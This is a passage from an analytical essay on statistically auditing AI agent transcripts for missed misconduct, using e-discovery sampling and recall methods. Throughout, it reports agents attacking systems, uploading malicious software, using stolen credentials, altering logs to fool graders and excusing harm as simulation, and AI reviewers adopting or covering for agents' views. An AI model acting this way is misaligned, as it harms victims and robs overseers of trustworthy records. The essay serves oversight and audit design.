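n ≈ 3 × N/m = 3 × 471.8 million / 10 ≈ 141 million

This is a little too high, because the rule ignores the share of transcripts the auditor has already read. If that share is f, each of the ten incidents has a 1 − f chance of staying unread, and the chance that all ten stay unread is at most (1 − f)¹⁰. This bound equals 5% when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a sample of this size is enough, and here it comes to 122 million transcripts.

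| Missed incidents to rule out | Random sample with no hits | Minimum for any audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 448 million | 425 million |
| 10 or more | 122 million | 42 million |
| 100 or more | 13.9 million | 4.2 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1.4 million | 425,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 141,000 | 42,000 |

Reading 122 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 1,000 people a year, and many transcripts take far longer. A sample of 2,000 excluded items, as in the Broiler Chicken order, could not rule out about 706,000 missed incidents. These figures don't include the flagged transcripts that Claude cleared.

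Even reading 122 million transcripts would not establish high recall. If the scan found the seven known transcripts and missed up to nine others, its recall could be as low as 7/16, or 44%. A single miss would bring recall down to 7/8, or 88%, so to show that recall was at least 90%, the auditor would have to rule out even one miss. That would mean reading 448 million transcripts, so sampling would save almost no work.

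An auditor could also reduce the number of transcripts to sample from. Network records might show that most of them came from machines with no internet connection, which can't have attacked anyone over the internet. If that left 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's July review, the auditor would have to read about 36,500 of them to rule out ten or more misses. But the auditor would then rely on the network records instead of the sample for the excluded transcripts, and Anthropic's July list of runs with internet access had left out the fourth incident.

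### Why a single miss can matter more

Lawyers can often tolerate missing 20% of the relevant emails because several emails may contain the same fact. If five emails mention a scorched casing and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will miss all five about once in 3,000 searches (0.2⁵). The real risk is higher because software tends to miss similar documents together. But a fact recorded in only one document has a 20% chance of being missed.

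Some audits of agents can tolerate misses too. Anthropic estimates that in about 0.025% of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. A random sample of 12,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A few examples are enough to reveal a problem like this, which the company can then try to train out. But a company that has to warn everyone its agents attacked needs to find every attack.

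For that second purpose, ordinary recall is a poor measure because it ignores severity. There seems to be no standard alternative, but a simple one would give each incident a weight:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of incidents found / total weight of all incidents

Anthropic tested an after-the-fact transcript monitor on the first three incidents it had disclosed. The monitor would have flagged two, but would probably have missed the one that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Plain recall is two out of three, or 67%. If the Mythos 5 incident has a weight of ten and the others have a weight of one, severity-weighted recall is 2/12, or 17%. With a weight of three, it is 40%. The auditor should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results, because it would otherwise be easy to choose flattering ones.

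In ordinary software logs, an average can hide this sort of failure. *TRAIL* (2026), a study of programs that sort log messages into types, calls a type rare if it has fewer than five messages. Rare types made up nearly 20% of all types but less than 0.01% of messages. A program could therefore sort every rare message wrongly and still be more than 99.99% accurate.

Severity weighting also makes it harder to guarantee a minimum level of recall, since an undiscovered incident could be worse than any known one. Suppose the incidents found have a total weight of 13, and an audit has ruled out more than nine misses. If each miss could have a weight of ten, severity-weighted recall could be as low as 13/103, or about 13%.

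### Sampling where the risk is higher

An auditor who suspects that some transcripts are riskier than others can read more of the riskier ones. Dubois and colleagues advise oversampling categories that are rare but critical, such as conversations about mental health crises. For agents, they suggest looking at runs that came close to their limits and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Anthropic's fourth incident would have fit the first of these groups, because it ended when the model ran out of tokens.

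The auditor can still estimate a total for the whole collection by scaling up each group separately, as the Broiler Chicken protocol does. Anthropic used a similar method to estimate how often models excused misconduct on computer and website tasks. It graded a sample of episodes from each family of tasks, then weighted each family's results by its number of episodes.

In a hypothetical example, 1.8 million of the 471.8 million unflagged transcripts look risky. Ten transcripts record incidents, and nine of those are in the risky group. The auditor can read 200,000 of the transcripts.

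| | Simple random sample | Half the readings from the risky group |
|---|---|---|
| Risky transcripts read | About 760 | 100,000 |
| Chance of reading at least one incident | 0.4% | 40% |
| Misses still plausible if there are no hits | 7,100 | 17,400 |

Risk-based sampling makes the auditor about 100 times more likely to find an incident, but it gives a weaker guarantee if the auditor finds nothing, because the auditor has read fewer of the other 470 million transcripts, where most of the plausible misses could be. The gain in the second row depends entirely on the auditor guessing correctly where the incidents are, while the guarantee in the third row holds even if that guess is wrong, provided that every transcript had a known chance of selection.

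Some tools don't meet that condition. *UniSage* (2025) describes a program that decides which software logs to keep. It scores rare log types higher, but also weighs severity so that trivial oddities don't displace serious faults. This is a sensible way to choose what to read first, but the program keeps only the top-scoring logs up to a fixed limit, so people can't use the logs they read to estimate what is in the rest.

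### Planting known examples

Instead of looking for real incidents that a scanner missed, an auditor can add artificial ones to the collection and count how many the scanner finds. If it finds all Q of them, the lowest plausible recall for examples of that kind is

0.05^(1/Q)

With 29 planted transcripts this comes to 90%, and with 299 it comes to 99%. These figures don't depend on the size of the collection, so a test with 29 transcripts seems to achieve what would otherwise take 448 million readings.

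However, the result applies only to incidents like the planted ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested recall this way by inserting errors into real scientific papers. In one configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type of error, 80% of another, and about 60% overall. An auditor who planted only the second type would have reported 80% recall. Auditors can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, and the incidents a scanner misses may well be of kinds that nobody anticipated.

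Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse a related test, in which an auditor takes real relevant items and creates variations of them, for example by paraphrasing. They stress that the result covers only the method of variation the auditor chose in advance. The original items must also be a random sample of all relevant items. Writing 300 variations on four known incidents would not produce 300 independent tests.

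With Q = 4, the same formula gives the 47% lower bound on recall for Anthropic's scan, which found all four known incidents again. That bound assumes that the four were a random sample of all such incidents, but they were not, because Anthropic's earlier scans had first found them and so they were incidents that a scan could find. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule out this kind of evidence because relevant items that a search has already selected can differ from the ones it missed.

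### Comparing two searches

If two people proofread the same text, the overlap between the errors they find gives a clue to how many errors both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, examines an estimate that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one reader finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of the errors are the same, then

estimated total ≈ a × b / c

Suppose one scanner finds eight incidents, another finds six, and four incidents appear in both sets. The first scanner found four of the second's six, so its recall seems to be about two-thirds, and its eight finds suggest 12 incidents in total. The scanners found ten different incidents between them, so about two are still missing.

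Pólya's argument requires the two readers to be independent. Scanners usually are not, because some incidents are hard for any scanner to spot. Suppose there are 60 easy incidents and 40 hard ones, and each scanner finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each scanner finds 58 incidents, and 49 of those are found by both. The estimated total is 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69. Together the scanners find 67, so their combined recall appears to be 98% but is really 67%.

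Anthropic's two scans show how this estimate can fail with small numbers. The July scan found three of the incidents and the wider scan found all four. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are missing, but it always suggests this when one search finds everything the other found. The two scans also were not independent, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it ran the second.

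Using more models doesn't necessarily help. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three model judges that graded agents' runs on web tasks. The judges' errors were correlated even among runs of similar length and outcome, and two of the judges shared an underlying model. The paper points out that nobody can work out how strongly the errors are correlated from the three judges' answers alone, without human labels or other outside evidence. An auditor would do better to compare a scanner's results with a different kind of record, such as network traffic or reports from victims. METR did this when it traced messages on the agents' board back to the agents' logs.

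### Letting a model label the sample

Reading 122 million transcripts is impossible for people but perhaps not for a language model. A model makes mistakes, but an auditor who knows how often can correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening:

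estimated prevalence = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of items that the model flags, q₁ is its recall, and q₀ is its specificity, meaning the share of harmless items that it does not flag. To measure q₀ and q₁, people have to label some of the items that the model has labeled.

This kind of correction works well when the thing sought is common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model used to find signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police incident logs. The researchers reviewed some of its labels by hand and used the results to adjust its totals. The model had overestimated how often all four types of vulnerability appeared, mostly because it flagged too many uncertain cases.

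When the target is rare, a tiny error in measured specificity can throw the estimate far off. Suppose a model reads a million transcripts and flags 1,020. In a test on 10,000 transcripts known to be harmless, it wrongly flagged ten, so its specificity appears to be 99.9%. If its recall is 80%, the formula gives 25 real cases per million. But ten errors in 10,000 is consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 99.82% to 99.95%. Over that range, the estimate runs from zero to about 680 cases per million.

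People could fix this by reading all 1,020 flagged transcripts. If they confirmed 20, the estimate would depend only on the model's recall, and at 80% recall it would be 20/0.8, or 25. But recall can vary greatly between types of transcript. In the analysis that Ameur and his co-authors cite, the three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. If a scanner's recall varied as much, 20 confirmed cases could mean anywhere from 24 to 111 real ones. An auditer who measured recall on short transcripts, because they are quicker to label, would get the lower number.

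Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random selection of the model's labels, where every item has a known chance of being checked. The estimate is then the average, over all items, of

g + (R/φ) × (y − g)

where g is the model's label, φ is the chance that a person checks the item, R is 1 if a person does and 0 otherwise, and y is the person's label. This estimate is right on average even if the model is bad. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

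Those agents succeeded or failed often enough for people to see plenty of both. Suppose instead that a model cleared 471.8 million transcripts, ten of them wrongly, and people checked a random 1% of the transcripts. They would read 4.7 million and have about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. Most such audits would give an estimate of zero misses, and nearly all the others would give an estimate of 100, because each miss found in a 1% sample counts as 100. The estimates would average ten over many audits, but no single audit would give the correct number.

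The standard correction fails when a scanner flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When p, the share flagged, is zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the gate's recall.

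The gate missed defects because its verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. It also used a language model to grade each conversation, and the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected those notes to the verdict. A test of the model alone could have shown good recall even if the full system never raised an alarm. Zhang and colleagues found that the system was worst at catching defects that appear only when a reader compares several turns of the conversation. In one test scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway.

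### An audit with known precision and unknown recall

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for systematic defects in 26.5 million Slovak web pages collected for training language models. The agent could count and search freely but could open only 300 documents per run. It turned each defect it found into a simple rule, such as a list of web addresses, that software could apply to the whole collection in under a second.

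Three runs, costing less than $3 each, produced seven rules. The largest matched 1,408,437 machine-generated pages, or 5.32% of the collection. To measure precision, a native speaker labelled a sample of the documents that each rule matched, mixed with random documents from the collection, without knowing where any of them came from. Six rules had precision between 53% and 100%. The seventh had a precision of 7%, about the same as the 8% rate of defects in the random documents. The samples were small, so the largest rule's true precision, measured at 74%, could be anywhere from 51% to 88%.

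Šuppa and colleagues acknowledge that these labels measure only precision and that they don't know the recall of any of the rules. Two of the 25 random documents that the speaker labelled were defective, which suggests roughly 2.1 million defective pages in the collection, though the figure could be as low as 0.6 million or as high as 6.6 million. The six rules that held up found about 1.2 million, so their combined recall could be around 55%, but it could also be below 20% or close to 100%.

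Even that guess is possible only because defective pages are common. In the same study, a model without the agent's tools read 300 random documents and also found the largest group of machine-generated pages, which would account for about 16 of the 300 on average. A group of 1,717 pages filled with adult search terms made up only about 0.006% of the collection, so 300 random documents had about a 2% chance of including one. The agent missed this group in all three runs. The model found it when it read 300 documents chosen from the 0.49% of pages that the language-detection software had been least sure were Slovak.

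## What if the records, or the reviewer, cannot be trusted?

The calculations so far assume that a log shows what the agent did and that the reviewer is trying to label it correctly. Lawyers make similar assumptions about emails, but legal rules and opposing parties give them grounds to do so.

### What protects a legal search

Most documents in a lawsuit were written before the dispute began. The engineer who emailed a colleague about a scorched heater casing wasn't writing for a judge or trying to evade a search tool. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must by law preserve relevant documents. Its opponent gains from finding gaps and can question employees under oath. A lawyer also has to certify that the company made a reasonable inquiry.

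Courts can make lawyers and their clients pay for an improper signature. Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* describes the Branhaven case, in which the plaintiff's lawyer certified a response before the plaintiff had access to its email servers. The court made client and lawyer jointly liable for what the defendants spent on processing the additional documents and on legal fees to expose the violation.

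Guha and colleagues distinguish careless searches from sabotage. Courts have punished parties for failing to supervise a search and for overlooking a database they should have known about, even when the mistake was honest. A separate rule covers intentional destruction. Judges have found intent where someone deleted thousands of emails, installed a program to find and delete particular files, or digitally altered a photograph.

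Sanctions are still rare. Guha and colleagues suggest this may be because nobody can reliably measure whether a party has complied, so the small number of sanctions is weak evidence that parties behave well.

When an AI company voluntarily scans its own logs, no opponent has a right to question its staff, and no lawyer certifies the result to a court. OpenAI did attest to METR that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, which is the nearest equivalent in the 2026 audits.

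### How a party can game its own search

The producing party usually chooses the software, trains it and labels the sample that tests it. If the search misses a damaging document, the other side bears the cost. Guha and colleagues identify six weak points in this arrangement, illustrated here with the heater company:

| Weak point | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training examples | The examples include no emails from the test laboratory, so the software never learns to find them |
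| Document contents | Someone changes a document so that the software misclassifies it |
| Combined requests | One model searches for both overheating and pricing, and the commoner topic drowns out the other |
| Stopping point | The company stops before the software reaches a small group of unusual documents |
| Validation | A good overall recall figure hides poor recall for one type of document |
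| Experience | The company knows from earlier lawsuits which settings miss short messages, and its opponent doesn't |

Most of these practices can also happen by accident, which makes abuse hard to prove. Courts would punish a company that secretly altered a document, but one that combines two requests, stops the review a little early or reports only overall recall can usually defend its choice as reasonable. Guha and colleagues expect most abuse to take these more defensible forms.

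In their example of poor validation, a company has 800 relevant technical reports and 200 relevant emails. The software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, within the usual range, but recall for emails is only 25%. If people admit things in emails that they leave out of reports, the company benefits from the missed emails.

Epic made a similar complaint in its antitrust case against Apple, saying that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatic email. Suppose all 3.8 million were responsive, and Apple had found every version of that email but only 57% of the other responsive documents. Apple would then have produced 1.6 million of about 2.8 million other documents, but its overall recall would still be 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76%. The parties had already agreed to leave large sets of duplicates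 out of the calculation, but they still argued about it.

The obvious remedy is to report recall separately for each type of document. Guha and colleagues recommend this, but acknowledge that it may be impossible when relevant documents are rare, because the sample would contain too few of each type. Auditors looking for rare misconduct in agent logs would have the same problem.

A party can also mislabel the validation sample. In the earlier example based on the Broiler Chicken order, the sample of 2,000 excluded documents contained 20 responsive ones, and estimated recall was 79%. If the company's lawyer had labeled ten of those 20 non-responsive, estimated recall would have been 86%. Under the order, the other side receives copies of missed documents only if the lawyer labels them responsive, so it wouldn't receive those ten.

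Still, Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is less of a danger than they had expected. The threat of sanctions deters the worst abuse, and a manipulated search often hides only some of the evidence, leaving the rest for the opponent to find. Broadcom, for example, uncovered Qualcomm's discovery abuse through search terms and by questioning witnesses. Their conclusion depends heavily on a capable opponent, and they also say that nobody has enough data to know how common abuse is.

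A search can suppress evidence even if nobody cheats. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence in their possession that helps the accused. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) simulated prosecutors using continuous active learning (CAL) on artificial data. When evidence for the defence was scarce and looked nothing like the evidence of guilt, software trained only on evidence of guilt was likely to miss it. The simulations don't show how often this happens in practice.

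Hartline and colleagues recommend searching separately for each kind of evidence. They also want prosecutors to be liable for withholding evidence that helps the defense even if nobody on the prosecution team knew it existed, because liability that depends on knowledge gives prosecutors less reason to look. An AI company that had to report only the incidents it knew about would also have less reason to look for others.

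### Showing an opponent only the borderline documents

The requesting party could check everything if it saw every document, but then it would also see private material that it has no right to. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, propose a way to catch a dishonest producing party while revealing as little as possible. It relies on a trusted third party, such as an email provider or the court system:

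1. The company gives the third party all its documents and says which ones are responsive.
2. The third party assumes that the rest are non-responsive and works out which of them are critical. A document is critical if the labels on all the others would still allow it to be responsive.
3. The opponent receives the supposedly responsive documents and the critical ones, and labels them.
4. A court settles any disagreement about a label.
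5. The third party sends the opponent every other document that could still be responsive, given the labels now settled.

Suppose software has scored the heater company's nine documents from 1 to 9. Everyone knows that some cutoff separates the responsive documents from the rest, but only the company knows where it is. In fact, documents 6 to 9 are responsive.

| Documents the company calls responsive | Opponent sees at first | Opponent sees in the end |
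|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8 and 9 (the truth) | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
| 8 and 9 | 7 to 9 | All nine |
| 6, 8 and 9 | All nine | All nine |

If the company tells the truth, only document 5 is critical. The opponent agrees that it is non-responsive, which proves that documents 1 to 4 are too, so the company reveals just one document unnecessarily.

If the company admits only to documents 8 and 9, document 7 becomes critical. The opponent sees that it is responsive, and the court agrees. That leaves no confirmed non-responsive document to show where the cutoff lies, so the third party has to release everything. If the company hides only document 7, no cutoff fits its labels and the third party releases everything immediately. The company therefore loses more privacy by lying than by telling the truth.

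Real software uses many features instead of one score, so the cutoff becomes a flat boundary in a space with many dimensions. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the method still gives the opponent every responsive document, and that no method with this guarantee can reveal fewer non-responsive ones. But that number may be large. If there are more features than documents, a boundary can usually be drawn to fit any set of labels, so every non-responsive document is critical and the opponent sees them all.

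The proof also requires a boundary that perfectly separates the two groups. Human judgments seldom produce one, and even the Virginia archivist contradicted himself when he classified the same emails a second time. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows for labelling mistakes and overlapping groups. It adds a check on the company's labels to each round of CAL, so that the opponent can verify them without seeing every document the reviewers read.

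They tested this on documents from TREC's 2009 legal tasks and compared it with a simpler safeguard in which the opponent sees everything the reviewers read. Recall was at most 10% lower, and the company revealed up to 75% fewer non-responsive documents. The experiments are good evidence that the method protects privacy, but they don't test how well it catches cheating, because the simulated company always labelled its documents honestly. The researchers couldn't predict how a dishonest company would behave. Their proofs about dishonest companies cover only the simple case in which each document has a single score.

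A similar arrangement could suit agent logs that contain customers' private information. A third party would hold all the logs, and an outside auditor would see only the borderline ones and those the company had flagged. The company would still have to hand over every log, and the logs would have to be accurate. If a false entry made an attack look like routine work, the log could end up neither flagged nor borderline, and the auditor would never see it.

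### What a recall estimate leaves out

Suppose a company's agents cause 100 serious incidents. Twenty leave no log, and 15 have logs with false entries that make the incidents look harmless. The other 65 have accurate logs, and a scanner flags 52 of them. An AI model then labels a sample to measure the scanner's recall, but the model recognises only 55 of the 65, including the 52 the scanner flagged.

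| Incidents included in the count | Number | Scanner's recall |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 52% |
| Incidents with a log | 80 | 65% |
| Incidents with an accurate log | 65 | 80% |
| Incidents the model recognises | 55 | 95% |

An auditor who relied on the model's labels would estimate recall at about 95%. If careful people labelled the sample instead, the estimate would fall to about 80%. Reading more logs would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it down to 52%.

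### Missing records

An auditor can't find a missing log by sampling the logs that exist, but counting them may show that some are missing. A company that launched 50,000 runs and has 49,200 logs is missing 800. To find out what happened in those runs, the auditor needs an independent record of them.

METR used the agents' message board to check how complete its transcripts were, but the agents may have been able to change the board too. By 19 July 2026, agents had gained administrator permissions on machines that ran the board, and OpenAI copied it the next day. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw them succeed. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out, partly because it had no transcripts from those last days.

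Companies should therefore keep the second record where agents can't alter it, and start keeping it before anything goes wrong. Email already has some of this protection, since deleting a message from one company's server doesn't remove it from the recipient's.

### False records

METR found clear evidence of altered log entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. These entries didn't match what the agent had done. All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

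In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not people. They believed the grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran that check. The agents tampered with their logs simply because they expected something to read them. The heater engineer had no such reason to falsify an email, but agents trained and tested with automated graders may often expect a grader to read their logs.

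The true share of altered transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because METR used an AI model to search for alterations and later found several cases that the search had missed. METR also looked for subtler or more extensive changes and found none. It argues that the agents were far from able to alter a log without a trace, and that it would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts if they had got that far. This is reasonable, especially since the agents shared their methods on the board. But METR didn't search the board thoroughly for reports of success, and much of its evidence came from the transcripts themselves.

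An elusion test wouldn't reveal a convincing false entry. A careful reviewer would label the entry harmless, and the test would count it as correctly excluded. To find the false entry, the auditor would have to compare the log with an independent record of what the agent's tools did.

Ordinary sampling would work well for that comparison if alterations were as common as METR found, at 7% of logs. A random sample of 40 would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered log. If the auditor compared 300 random logs with reliable independent records and found no discrepancies, they could use the rule of three to estimate that less than about 1% of the collection was altered. That would help them judge how far to trust the collection, though it wouldn't rule out a few altered logs among millions.

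### Mistaken or partial reviewers

GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of METR's reading, was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Anthropic likewise used Claude to search for misconduct by Claude.

METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another AI analyst to review the case, and its assessment was worse: it suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved it.

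METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. A model that had cooperated with other agents in the attack might also cover for them. A simpler explanation fits the evidence equally well: the model is too ready to accept whatever justification it reads. Either fault would make an audit too lenient.

Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors had a similar weakness and would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5. They judged that the attack wasn't doing any real harm because they accepted the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

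A recall estimate can reveal this kind of error, but only if someone who wouldn't make the same error labels the sample. If the same monitors had labelled the Mythos 5 transcript for a validation test, they would probably have cleared it again.

Using a different model for validation is an easy improvement, though different models can still make the same mistakes. An auditor could also change what the reviewer sees. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the text that came before them. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. This suggests that a second reviewer should see the agent's actions and their results without its explanations. But many entries make little sense without context, so an auditor could use one reviewer that sees the full transcript and one that doesn't, and have people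 read the transcripts on which they disagree.

Anthropic also reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch these behaviours, though it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

People also need to reread some transcripts that every reviewer has cleared, as well as those in dispute. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its analysts' errors, but the transcripts are so long that it is hard to find the time.

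The choice of human reviewer matters too. Even careful, honest staff may find it easier to accept a reassuring explanation of their own company's product's behaviour. Guha and colleagues suggest that courts could appoint an independent expert who would see a party's software and data but keep the data confidential. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an investigation of its incidents is similar in some ways. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Unlike a court-appointed expert, METR has access because the company agreed to it.

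### Agents that state their reasons

A defender of log audits could reply that most current agents are very open about what they do, and that their logs are franker than the emails lawyers can usually expect to find. The agents that METR studied often wrote plainly that they were cheating and discussed how to falsify their transcripts. They showed little interest in changing the record of their own reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read that reasoning too. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence in its four incidents. One of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

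Agent logs are worth reading now because a false entry in the record of an agent's actions is much easier to catch if the agent has written beside it that the test worked.

But an openly stated reason may not be the real one. Mythos 5 openly stated its belief that it was in a simulation, and that statement misled the monitors. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Models also don't always write down everything that affects their decisions.

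Agents may not stay this open, either. METR suggests, but isn't sure, that the agents ignored their reasoning records because OpenAI tries not to train models on what they write there. If so, a company that started rewarding or punishing models for their written reasoning could give them a motive to disguise it. Who a model expects to read its answers may also matter. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
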